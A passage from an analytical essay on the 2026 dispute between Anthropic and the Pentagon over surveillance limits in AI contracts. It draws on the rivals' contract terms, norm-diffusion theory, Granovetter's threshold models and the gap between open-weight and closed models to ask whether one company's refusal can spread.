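Nvidia's terms are the best known among the newcomers. Advisor Perspectives (2026), republishing a Bloomberg report, quotes a person familiar with the agreement who said that Nvidia will not impose any usage policy or model licence that restricts the Pentagon beyond US law and constitutional authority. The Pentagon's use is to be consistent with Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under law, with no stated means of monitoring. Michael said the Pentagon had deliberately included open-source suppliers. Once a developer has released a model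 for anyone to download, the licence is almost its only way to control how the model is used, and Nvidia agreed not to use the licence to add restrictions on the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had a reason unrelated to surveillance for signing so many suppliers. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and he had just seen why in the dispute with Anthropic. Officials also told the New York Times that they hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

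| Firm | Date (2026) | Permitted use | Surveillance wording | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February; in the 1 May list as SpaceX | "All lawful use" | No public wording | No public terms |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with 2 March amendment | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" | Cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff, right to end the contract |
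| Google | Late April | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No veto; Google must help adjust filters on request |
| Nvidia | 1 May | Lawful operational use, with no company limits beyond US law | Use consistent with Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights | No stated monitoring |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, Oracle | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | No public wording | No public terms |

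OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's own terms to every AI company. Two months later, Google and Nvidia accepted less strict terms, as far as the known wording shows, which suggests that OpenAI's terms had not become the industry's minimum.

### What the employees' letters achieved

Some of the pressure to follow Anthropic came from its rivals' own employees. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day OpenAI reached its deal. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number at almost a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also asked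 for the same red lines in a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a third letter, which went to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April. They asked for more than Anthropic had, wanting Google to reject all classified work because nobody at the company could see what happened on classified networks. Google signed its agreement within about a day. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate of around a thousand eventual signatures from a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. DeepMind's British staff then began a campaign for a union, which *UK-based Google DeepMind workers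 vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes as potentially the first at a leading AI lab.

OpenAI is the only developer where protest visibly changed a contract. Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and it was amended three days after he announced it. Employees objected and at least one senior employee resigned, but customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines, so critics could accuse him of inconsistency as well as of helping with surveillance.

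Google faced less criticism than OpenAI. The same DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it internally. A former employee who resigned in the company's 2018 dispute over military work said that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence and was disappointed that they attracted less debate. If outsiders had been enforcing a norm against surveillance work, those weaker terms should have brought Google more blame than OpenAI received.

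### Shared words and hidden terms

By May, almost everyone involved was on record against mass domestic surveillance. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson refers to a "private and public sector consensus" against such surveillance without appropriate human oversight. OpenAI said that the Pentagon considers it illegal and had no plans to use the company's models for it. A Pentagon official told Axios that OpenAI's amendment proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

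The Pentagon's argument is coherent, since a clause against an already illegal practice adds no protection. But the agreement is mostly on the term "mass surveillance", because the Pentagon's definition leaves out both bulk purchases of Americans' data and incidental collection. Only OpenAI's amendment is known to address purchases. The Pentagon accepted it, which suggests that such a limit is workable and makes it harder to explain why the other suppliers did not get one.

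Congress has had trouble finding out what the contracts contain. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight. She also asked in her letter (Warren, 2026) whether the Pentagon had offered any of the firms wording that it denied to Anthropic, whether it uses AI on bulk data about Americans, and whether the contracts permit incidental surveillance. According to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), she urged the seven firms other than OpenAI to publish their agreements in full.

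The most detailed evidence since then comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers that the government released in response. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside military units, which supports part of what OpenAI said about its safeguards. The government blacked out the whole of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released those firms' agreements for classified networks.

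Critics worry more about one released document, a version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This clause would undercut OpenAI's main claim, because its safety software can protect people only if it sometimes refuses. OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the language. However, Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a paper both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number as the released document. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but a few hours later told the publication to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI's account may well be right, since agencies do release the wrong files. Still, the confusion shows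 that outsiders can establish little even when they have part of the text.

OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance. The contract alone cannot show whether the Pentagon has complied. OpenAI says it can verify its red lines independently, but it has not published any results. Google has no comparable way to check how its AI is used on the classified networks.

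## How does one actor's stand spread to others?

By May 2026 Anthropic's rivals had adopted its language on mass surveillance but, apart from OpenAI's amendment, little of its substance. Both a failing norm and one that is only beginning can look like this. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), is the usual starting point for telling them apart. It describes a life cycle with three phases: emergence, cascade and internalization. Its examples are mainly norms among states, such as votes for women and the laws of war.

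### The norm life cycle

New norms emerge mainly through the efforts of norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that promote a norm and try to persuade others to adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain what drives them without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, since the work is demanding and may bring no material return. Much of their persuasion consists of renaming a familiar practice. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They did much better once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

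Some people who promote new norms also break accepted rules on purpose. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences and went on hunger strike, and their punishment helped spread their message. Anthropic's punishment may have helped spread its message too. On 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced his ban, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic's Pentagon dispute and military AI governance in 2026* (2026). But anger at OpenAI's deal probably explains part of the rise.

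In a norm cascade, adoption speeds up because others have already adopted the norm. Governments that have accepted it press the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions, helped by international organisations and campaign networks. Late adopters can join without much conviction. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, they want to look legitimate and fit in with countries they regard as their peers, and their leaders want to be well thought of.

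In the internalization phase, people build the norm into law, routine and training and follow it without debate. Hardly anyone now argues about whether women should vote, for example. Professionals and officials maintain such norms largely out of habit.

A norm passes a tipping point between emergence and cascade, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted it. They date the tipping point for women's suffrage to around 1930. Campaigners needed more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to win over the first twenty states, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Until 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without it. We can therefore recognise a cascade while it is happening by checking whether new adopters are acting without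 such pressure.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its aim without it, or if other states look to it for moral reasons. Not every powerful state has to adopt early. The United States and Britain granted women the vote ten to twenty years after the pioneers, New Zealand, Australia and Finland. Finnemore and Sikkink present all this as tentative and concede that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point when they do. A threshold of a third of some sixty states is also a poor guide to a market with a handful of leading AI developers, where one firm can change the share of adopters substantially.

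### What Dunant had besides the idea

In June 1859 Henri Dunant, a Geneva businessman, arrived near Solferino in northern Italy just after a battle between Austrian and Franco-Sardinian forces. Thousands of wounded men had almost no medical care, and he spent several days helping townspeople nurse soldiers from both sides. In 1862 he published a short book about it, proposing that each country train volunteers in peacetime to care for the wounded and that governments agree on a principle to protect this work. Armies then treated captured surgeons and medical supplies as spoils of war, so he was asking commanders to give up something they valued.

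Without Gustave Moynier, Dunant might have remained only the writer of a moving book. Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a Geneva charity, took up Dunant's proposals, and in February 1863 the two men and three others formed the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. One member, General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, had commanded the Swiss army and once taught the future Napoleon III, so the committee had someone generals would listen to and a route to the French emperor.

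It also had the support of the Swiss government, which invited other states to a diplomatic conference. Twelve states, including France, signed the first Geneva Convention on 22 August 1864, and Britain joined the following year. Finnemore and Sikkink regard French and British support as essential to the convention's near universal acceptance in Europe.

The 1864 Geneva Convention turned concern for wounded soldiers into duties that one army could accuse another of breaking. Armies had to care for the wounded of either side and spare ambulances, hospitals and their staff, which were to be marked with a red cross on a white ground. The enemy could see when a gunner fired on that flag. Each government also benefited from the rules because they protected its own wounded. The Red Cross then helped states teach the rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised violations. Dunant went bankrupt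 in 1867 and the committee forced him out, but by then the norm no longer depended on him.

Anthropic has an organisation, but it exists to build and sell AI, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that an organisation's other aims shape the norms it promotes. Anthropic's terms were never a treaty, and most of the contracts that might contain similar terms are secret. The largest difference from Dunant's case is in the allies. The US government is the critical state for a norm against mass surveillance of Americans, because nobody can achieve that aim without it, and it punished Anthropic. Dunant could offer a general a matching concession from the enemy, but Anthropic can't offer the government anything similar. If a government stops watching its own population, the benefit goes to its citizens.

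### Can a company start a norm?

Earlier research on international campaigns mostly treated large companies as opponents. In *The Role of Business in Global Governance*, Flohr, Rieth and colleagues (2010) studied companies that promote norms themselves. A firm can present its own code of conduct as best practice, lobby its competitors to adopt it, help set up a joint self-regulation scheme, and take part in later revisions.

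In a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez report that Flohr and colleagues expected firms with the most reputation to lose to be the most likely norm entrepreneurs, and found that firms selling to consumers took this role far more often than firms selling to other businesses. The events of 2026 fit this only partly. OpenAI changed its contract while customers were boycotting ChatGPT, but Google, which also depends on the public, accepted weaker terms and drew less criticism.

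Companies often have a more commercial motive than Dunant's. Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf found that a firm that has taken on a costly standard wants its competitors to bear the same cost. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer its terms to every AI company looks like an example. This motive may make a firm a persistent campaigner, because it loses business each time a rival undercuts it, but it also makes the firm easy to distrust. According to *From Business Case to Public Case?*, a summary from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, Wolf and Sandra Schwindenhammer argue that companies that set norms have to meet standards of legitimacy, or their rules may not serve the public interest. The Pentagon made a blunt version of this argument when it complained that nobody elected Anthropic's managers.

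Microsoft has already tried to start a norm against certain government uses of technology. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which states would promise not to launch cyberattacks on technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them as weapons. Smith drew openly on Dunant's legacy, comparing technology companies to the Red Cross and saying they should become a neutral "Digital Switzerland".

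Governments were slow to respond. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted the idea in India that November, it drew little interest in Delhi, according to a column in the Indian Express (2017). According to War on the Rocks, officials had already asked why an earlier Microsoft paper proposed rules for states but none for industry. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies responded with the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they promised to protect all customers and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". By July 2019 it had 110 members. The French government backed the effort in November 2018 with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which it had planned closely with Microsoft, but the main cyber powers did not sign.

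Gorwa and Peez judge that the Accord's provisions "seem neither shared nor understood". Its public text had four points and eight sentences. Some members described it as a campaign against cybercrime, and one likened it to NATO's promise of collective defence. No body checked compliance, whereas the Global Network Initiative, an older scheme on censorship and privacy, has outside assessors examine its members every two years. Google did not join. Smaller firms used their membership to advertise themselves beside Microsoft, but Facebook and Cisco joined without issuing a statement, which suggests that publicity was not the only motive. *Microsoft's Tech Accord*, published by openDemocracy, pointed out that the text did not settle what a member would do if a government demanded private data and cited an urgent threat, which is much the same situation as in Anthropic's dispute.

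Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato, in the same book, think it is a mistake to judge Microsoft by the fate of one proposal, because the company also shapes behaviour through its products, its advice to governments and the centres where officials can inspect its software. Gorwa and Peez allow that norms often begin as loose standards and harden later. They also suggest that one reason for Microsoft's campaign was to win back trust after Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013. Microsoft was the first partner in that programme, through which the National Security Agency obtained users' data from American technology companies.

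Microsoft had an organisation, a coalition and a friendly government, which is more than Anthropic has had. But it was without the states whose conduct it wanted to change, and its coalition grew partly because members gave up so little by joining. Anthropic's refusal was expensive, which makes the company's commitment easier to believe but also gives other firms a reason not to copy it.

### Opponents, and adopters who change the meaning

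The life cycle is a less reliable guide to a case still in progress because scholars developed it largely from norms that succeeded. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield 2015) describes this problem as case selection bias. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point. They mention the temperance movement, which failed although many of its organisers also fought slavery or campaigned for women's votes. They suggest that norms spread most readily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality, and mass surveillance fits neither description easily. But a theory drawn mainly from successes doesn't show which early signs also preceded failures. Public sympathy and letters from employees could come before either success or failure.

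A related complaint is that the model assumes steady progress from one phase to the next. Broeders and van den Berg cite Xymena Kurowska, who objects that it often assumes a fixed end point and leaves out the debate over whether a norm should prevail.

Bloomfield's remedy is to study "norm antipreneurs", the actors who resist a new norm. He argues that researchers have underrated the large advantages these actors have when the existing rule is well entrenched. In the Anthropic dispute, the two sides would disagree about which rule was the existing one. Anthropic can point out that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two limits for more than a year before demanding their removal, which would make the Pentagon the one promoting a new norm. The Pentagon can reply that armed forces have long decided for themselves how to use what they buy, and that a supplier with standing limits on lawful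 operations was new. On that view, the Pentagon is the antipreneur and has the advantages Bloomfield describes.

The Pentagon's rule that suppliers must accept any lawful use has spread much faster than Anthropic's. Hegseth put it in writing and, according to ASIS International, allowed 180 days for it to go into every AI contract. Finnemore and Sikkink say that written rules help a norm by making clear what counts as a breach. The Pentagon also had contracts for firms that accepted and a penalty for the one that refused, and each firm that signed made it easier for the next to defend signing. This resembles a norm cascade, but it may only be one buyer's terms of purchase, since firms that signed for the contracts need not believe that suppliers ought to accept any lawful use. If they do not, the practice could end when the Pentagon stops insisting on it.

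Adopters can also change a norm as they take it up. Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) found that Southeast Asian governments seldom accepted or rejected an outside norm whole. Local actors changed it to fit their existing beliefs. The limit on surveillance changed in a similar way once it reached firms that accepted the government's claim that law is the proper boundary. In OpenAI's contract it became a ban on intentional surveillance, and in Google's reported terms it became a statement of what the system "should not be used for".

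Someone who shares Anthropic's view will call this dilution. Acharya is more sympathetic to adapters, because the beliefs they start from may belong to a legitimate order of their own, as deference to elected government certainly does. OpenAI may also have had to reword its limits to get the Pentagon to accept a clause on bought data. Google's version is harder to defend on these grounds, since it gained no known binding limit.

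Antje Wiener argues in *Enacting meaning-in-use* (2009) that people reveal the different meanings they attach to a norm when they dispute it, especially in a crisis. Few people outside the field had asked whether "surveillance" includes buying location records until a contract depended on the answer. Wiener (2020) adds that critical researchers think a norm can be good only if it is contested, because legitimacy requires shared values and accepted ways of regulating. So the dispute over definitions does not by itself mean the norm is dying. Secrecy is a greater problem, because legislators and customers cannot contest a clause that the government has blacked out.

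### Which phase the evidence of 2026 fits

Almost everyone already says they oppose mass domestic surveillance, but the limit Anthropic defended, which would bind the government even where the law does not, is still in the emergence phase. In early March, Axios saw the refusal as part of a broader "No" from corporate America. Two days later, Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treated it as evidence of how far the administration would go to make large technology companies comply. The eight agreements of 1 May fit the Chatham House reading better. Like states before 1930, the developers moved only as far as pressure pushed them, and no large developer is known to have adopted Anthropic's limits unprompted.

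Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, and suffrage campaigners took more than eighty years to reach their tipping point, so the lack of a cascade so far is weak evidence about the eventual outcome. Actors can also comply with a norm they have refused to sign up to. Bloomfield noted in 2015 that the United States, China, Russia and India had rejected the treaty banning landmines but largely conformed to it, especially by not selling mines.

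The early suffrage states also suggest that the first government to adopt a limit like Anthropic's need not be the American one. Another country could write into its AI contracts a ban on mass surveillance of its own population, including surveillance that uses bought data. That would not directly protect the secretary in Phoenix. But Finnemore and Sikkink found that campaigners who are in a minority at home often use norms from abroad to strengthen their case, and an American legislator could cite a working contract clause from an ally.

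## How many refusals would it take?

Finnemore and Sikkink left open why norms reach a tipping point when they do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had partly answered this twenty years earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He argued that members of a group have different thresholds, and that a person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

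### A crowd of a hundred and a group of nine

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 is willing to riot alone and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows this way until all 100 have joined.

Then he changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2, which raises the average from 49.5 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but nobody will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there.

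If r is the share of the crowd already rioting, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which happens at 100 percent in the original crowd and at 1 percent in the altered crowd.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group ends up doing. A newspaper would describe one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, the fact that eight firms accepted the Pentagon's terms doesn't show how close they were to refusing. They may all have been far from it, or some might have refused if one more firm had.

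He also applied the model to strikes. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for someone the employer can easily dismiss, so he expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with tenure would. A developer that depends on government work is in a similar position to an untenured teacher.

The table applies the model to Anthropic and the eight firms, with Anthropic's threshold first in each row. All the thresholds are invented because nobody has measured a real firm's.

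| Situation | Thresholds | Firms that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| Same group, after punishment adds 1 to every other firm | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Keener group | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Keener group, after punishment adds 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 9 |
| Keener group, after punishment adds 2 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1 |

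In the evenly spread group, Anthropic's refusal eventually leads every other firm to refuse. Now suppose the government punishes Anthropic, and each of the other firms then needs one more firm to refuse before it will. No firm has a threshold of 1 any more, so Anthropic refuses alone, and the government hasn't had to threaten the others. In the keener group, refusal still spreads after a mild punishment but not after a harsher one, so the effect of a penalty depends on how close the other firms already were to refusing.

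Several people expected the supply chain risk designation to work this way. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that in early March, trade groups representing Google, Apple and other companies warned President Trump of harmful effects on the rest of the industry. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 17 former officials from both parties told the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). EFF, which also supported Anthropic in court, argues that the government meant the designation as punishment, while the Pentagon says it was protecting its operations. A rival deciding whether to refuse faces the same consequences either way, and an official who thinks suppliers' limits endanger soldiers would find the deterrent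 useful.

There is little evidence that the designation raised thresholds. The warnings are predictions from people who wanted it removed. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI was already negotiating. Anthropic's later growth may have lowered some thresholds, because rivals saw that a company can survive the designation.

The small number of firms makes any forecast less reliable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran Granovetter's model with simulated people who occasionally act against their own thresholds. In one test, they drew crowds of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, all of them reached it, because someone would join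 early by chance and bring participation up to the next person's threshold.

Groups of ten stayed unpredictable even with the randomness, because one unusual member leaves a larger gap in a small group and fewer people are around to bridge it. So even someone who knew the nine firms' average attitude could not say with much confidence whether a refusal would spread among them, because that would depend on which firm was next in line.

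### The 25 percent experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced tipping points in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the players at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

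The researchers then placed confederates in each group, who kept typing a different name whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others had switched. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

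Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player picks the name that has paid best in recent rounds, roughly the last twelve by their estimate. When a quarter of possible partners never give up the new name, some players will meet several of them in a short time and switch. Each switch makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely.

Three refusals out of nine would exceed 25 percent but would not necessarily bring along the rest. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and their model gives other values under different assumptions. A more serious obstacle is that the incentives differ. Players in their experiment gained only by matching each other, so anyone who kept the old name after the group had switched lost money in almost every round. But a firm that keeps selling after its rivals refuse wins the contract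 with less competition, and each further refusal lets it ask a higher price.

In the two-developer game at the start, the developers want to match each other only once blame makes selling alone unattractive. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a convention changes among people who already want to agree, but it provides little evidence about how to get rival sellers to want that.

The temptation to sell when rivals refuse also complicates Granovetter's model, in which each additional participant only makes it easier for others to join. A firm might refuse once three rivals have, because the government is unlikely to blacklist four developers at once, but reconsider if so many others refuse that it could be the only seller left.

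### What a public refusal can reveal

Thresholds depend on what each actor thinks the others want, and people often hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People who dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, and it leads everyone to overestimate the government's support. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few people speak up, the opposition grows, and others find it safe to speak too. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that same year, surprising both their leaders and the people who overthrew them.

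On this theory, a public refusal could matter even if it changed nobody's mind, because it might show reluctant firms that they are not alone. Something similar happened among employees in March, when 37 engineers, scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). One was Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. The group's brief called the risk designation an arbitrary use of power that harmed public debate about AI. But a person can hold that view and still think that developers should accept any lawful use, and an employee risks less by signing a brief than a company does by refusing a contract.

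Google's own conduct is closer to what Kuran describes, since it reportedly sought stricter contract wording, then accepted much weaker terms and defended the deal in public. If other firms also asked for limits in private and gave up, each may believe its rivals never cared about them.

Firms can also falsify preferences in the opposite direction from Kuran's citizens, who hide their dislike of a powerful government. A company that sells to the public may hide its willingness to work for such a government. Almost every developer involved has condemned mass domestic surveillance, which is easy to do. If some of them do not mean it, revealing their private views would show less opposition than their public statements suggest and make refusing harder.

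### The buyer needs only one seller

Unlike a strike, which can succeed even if some people keep working, a boycott by suppliers can fail because of one firm. If eight of the nine firms refuse but the ninth sells, the Pentagon still gets a model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of nine suppliers has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. So the buyer finds a seller 61 percent of the time, even though each firm is very likely to refuse. For a 90 percent chance that all nine refuse, each would have to be nearly 99 percent likely to refuse. If we count only the four developers whose models the Pentagon seems to have wanted most (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, all four refuse about 66 percent of the time.

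It is unrealistic to assume that firms decide independently, and norms matter here because they make firms' decisions depend on one another. Suppose that half the time there is a strong norm and every firm refuses, and half the time there is no norm and each firm independently refuses with a probability of 0.8. The average firm still refuses 90 percent of the time, but all nine refuse in about 57 percent of cases instead of 39. Dependence can also help the buyer, because each firm that signs makes it easier for the next to sign.

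### Open-weight models cannot refuse

If the buyer can download a good enough open-weight model, that model is in effect a tenth supplier with zero probability of refusing. The probability that all ten refuse is then zero, however likely the other nine are to refuse. The question is then how much worse a model the buyer must accept if every closed developer refuses.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The second figure is probably more relevant to the Pentagon, which would have obvious reasons to avoid a Chinese model on classified networks.

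Other measures of the gap vary. Open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to the group's overview page, *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on their questions. Closed developers may also have stronger models they have not released, as Raschka points out, which would make the true gap larger.

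Ergo's 177-day gap means that a closed model first reached its score in about 9 June 2026. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February. By this index, anyone can now download an American company's model that is more capable than any that Anthropic or its rivals sold to the public when the dispute began.

For surveillance, how far open models lag behind the best closed ones matters less than whether they are good enough for the job. Working out that a phone belongs to a particular school secretary in Phoenix does not get harder each year. Once an open model can do it reliably, later refusals cannot take that ability away. If closed models were already good enough in February, and every closed developer had refused then and stuck to it, they would have delayed this use by roughly the length of that lag.

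An agency that downloads a model still needs secure computers, people to connect the model to its databases, and someone to fix it when it fails. Closed developers sell that help with their models, and OpenAI's contract provides for its engineers to work inside military units. But the Pentagon has begun to buy such support for open models too. Breaking Defense reported in May that Emil Michael described the Pentagon's use of open-source suppliers as "a new effort". According to TechSpot, Nvidia's part of that effort centres on its open Nemotron models, which are designed for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

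A serious argument against refusing is that, if the surveillance will happen anyway, withholding the best model may leave the sorting to a weaker one, which is more likely to mistake the secretary for somebody else. Supporters of refusing can answer that weaker models also process fewer people and find fewer hidden connections, and that a company is not obliged to improve a practice it thinks wrong. Which consideration matters more depends on how the errors are distributed, and nobody outside the agencies has the data to tell.

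### What one refusal can still do

A single refusal can delay a buyer, raise its costs, reveal what it asked for and give others a position to cite. Anthropic's refusal has done some of each.

The delay was modest. On 10 September, just after the deadline for removing Claude, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The work on Maven, the targeting software, had moved months before. The BBC's report of the final removal, republished in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), dates from the first days of October. The Pentagon had missed its own deadline by about a month, and nobody has explained why, as Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes.

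However, the seven months from the order to the final removal measure how long the Pentagon took to replace a product, and it was never without one. It kept using Claude during the switch, and it had signed with xAI before the dispute became a ban. Michael, who led the negotiations against Anthropic and so is not neutral, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. An anonymous official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features the military's own platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents.

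Anthropic's removal may have hurt future refusers as much as it hurt the Pentagon. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small AI firms began to get calls from generals and investors after the removal. The Pentagon faced a seven-month migration because Anthropic's model was the only one on the classified networks. The next company to refuse will be one of several, so the Pentagon will be able to replace it faster. The Pentagon will also have less reason to be alarmed, which might make the punishment milder.

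Exposure has probably been the larger effect. The demand for "any lawful use" applied to every AI supplier, but it became a public controversy because one of them refused and gave its reasons. Anthropic's lawsuit then put Michael's memo and private emails on the record. Senator Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails", and she could ask for the terms of eight contracts because people now knew that such terms were in dispute. When Biddle reported the Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses, readers already had a reason to care. Exposure alone does not restrain anyone, and if the public is indifferent, it may reassure the buyer.

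A refusal also gives later negotiators specific terms to ask for. Critics judged OpenAI's contract by Anthropic's two limits, and the amendment that followed covered purchased data. A firm that wants such a clause next year can cite both Anthropic's position and the wording the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI.

In Granovetter's model, a refusal that no other firm has followed still counts toward the others' thresholds. In the second row of the table, the other firms are waiting for two refusers and have seen one. If the full D.C. Circuit overturned the designation, or a new administration dropped the penalty, their thresholds might fall back to where they were, and Anthropic's refusal would then be enough for the firm that needs only one. Firms that have signed would first have to leave contracts that earn them money, which is harder than declining to sign. Anthropic would also have to be still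 refusing. If it had given up its limits to win back the Pentagon's business, the count would be zero again, and another company would have to go first.

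## What happened when companies refused before?

Companies refused governments long before February 2026, and most of those refusals are old enough to have had consequences. Six of them concern surveillance, weapons or executions. Some lasted and some faded, possibly because a company's promise fades unless the company builds it into a product or a government backs it with law.

### Qwest and the call records

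After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA asked American phone companies for their customers' call records, which show who called whom and when. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over the records and that Qwest had refused. The newspaper later said it could not confirm its account of Verizon and BellSouth. Qwest had 15 million customers, according to the Associated Press (2006).

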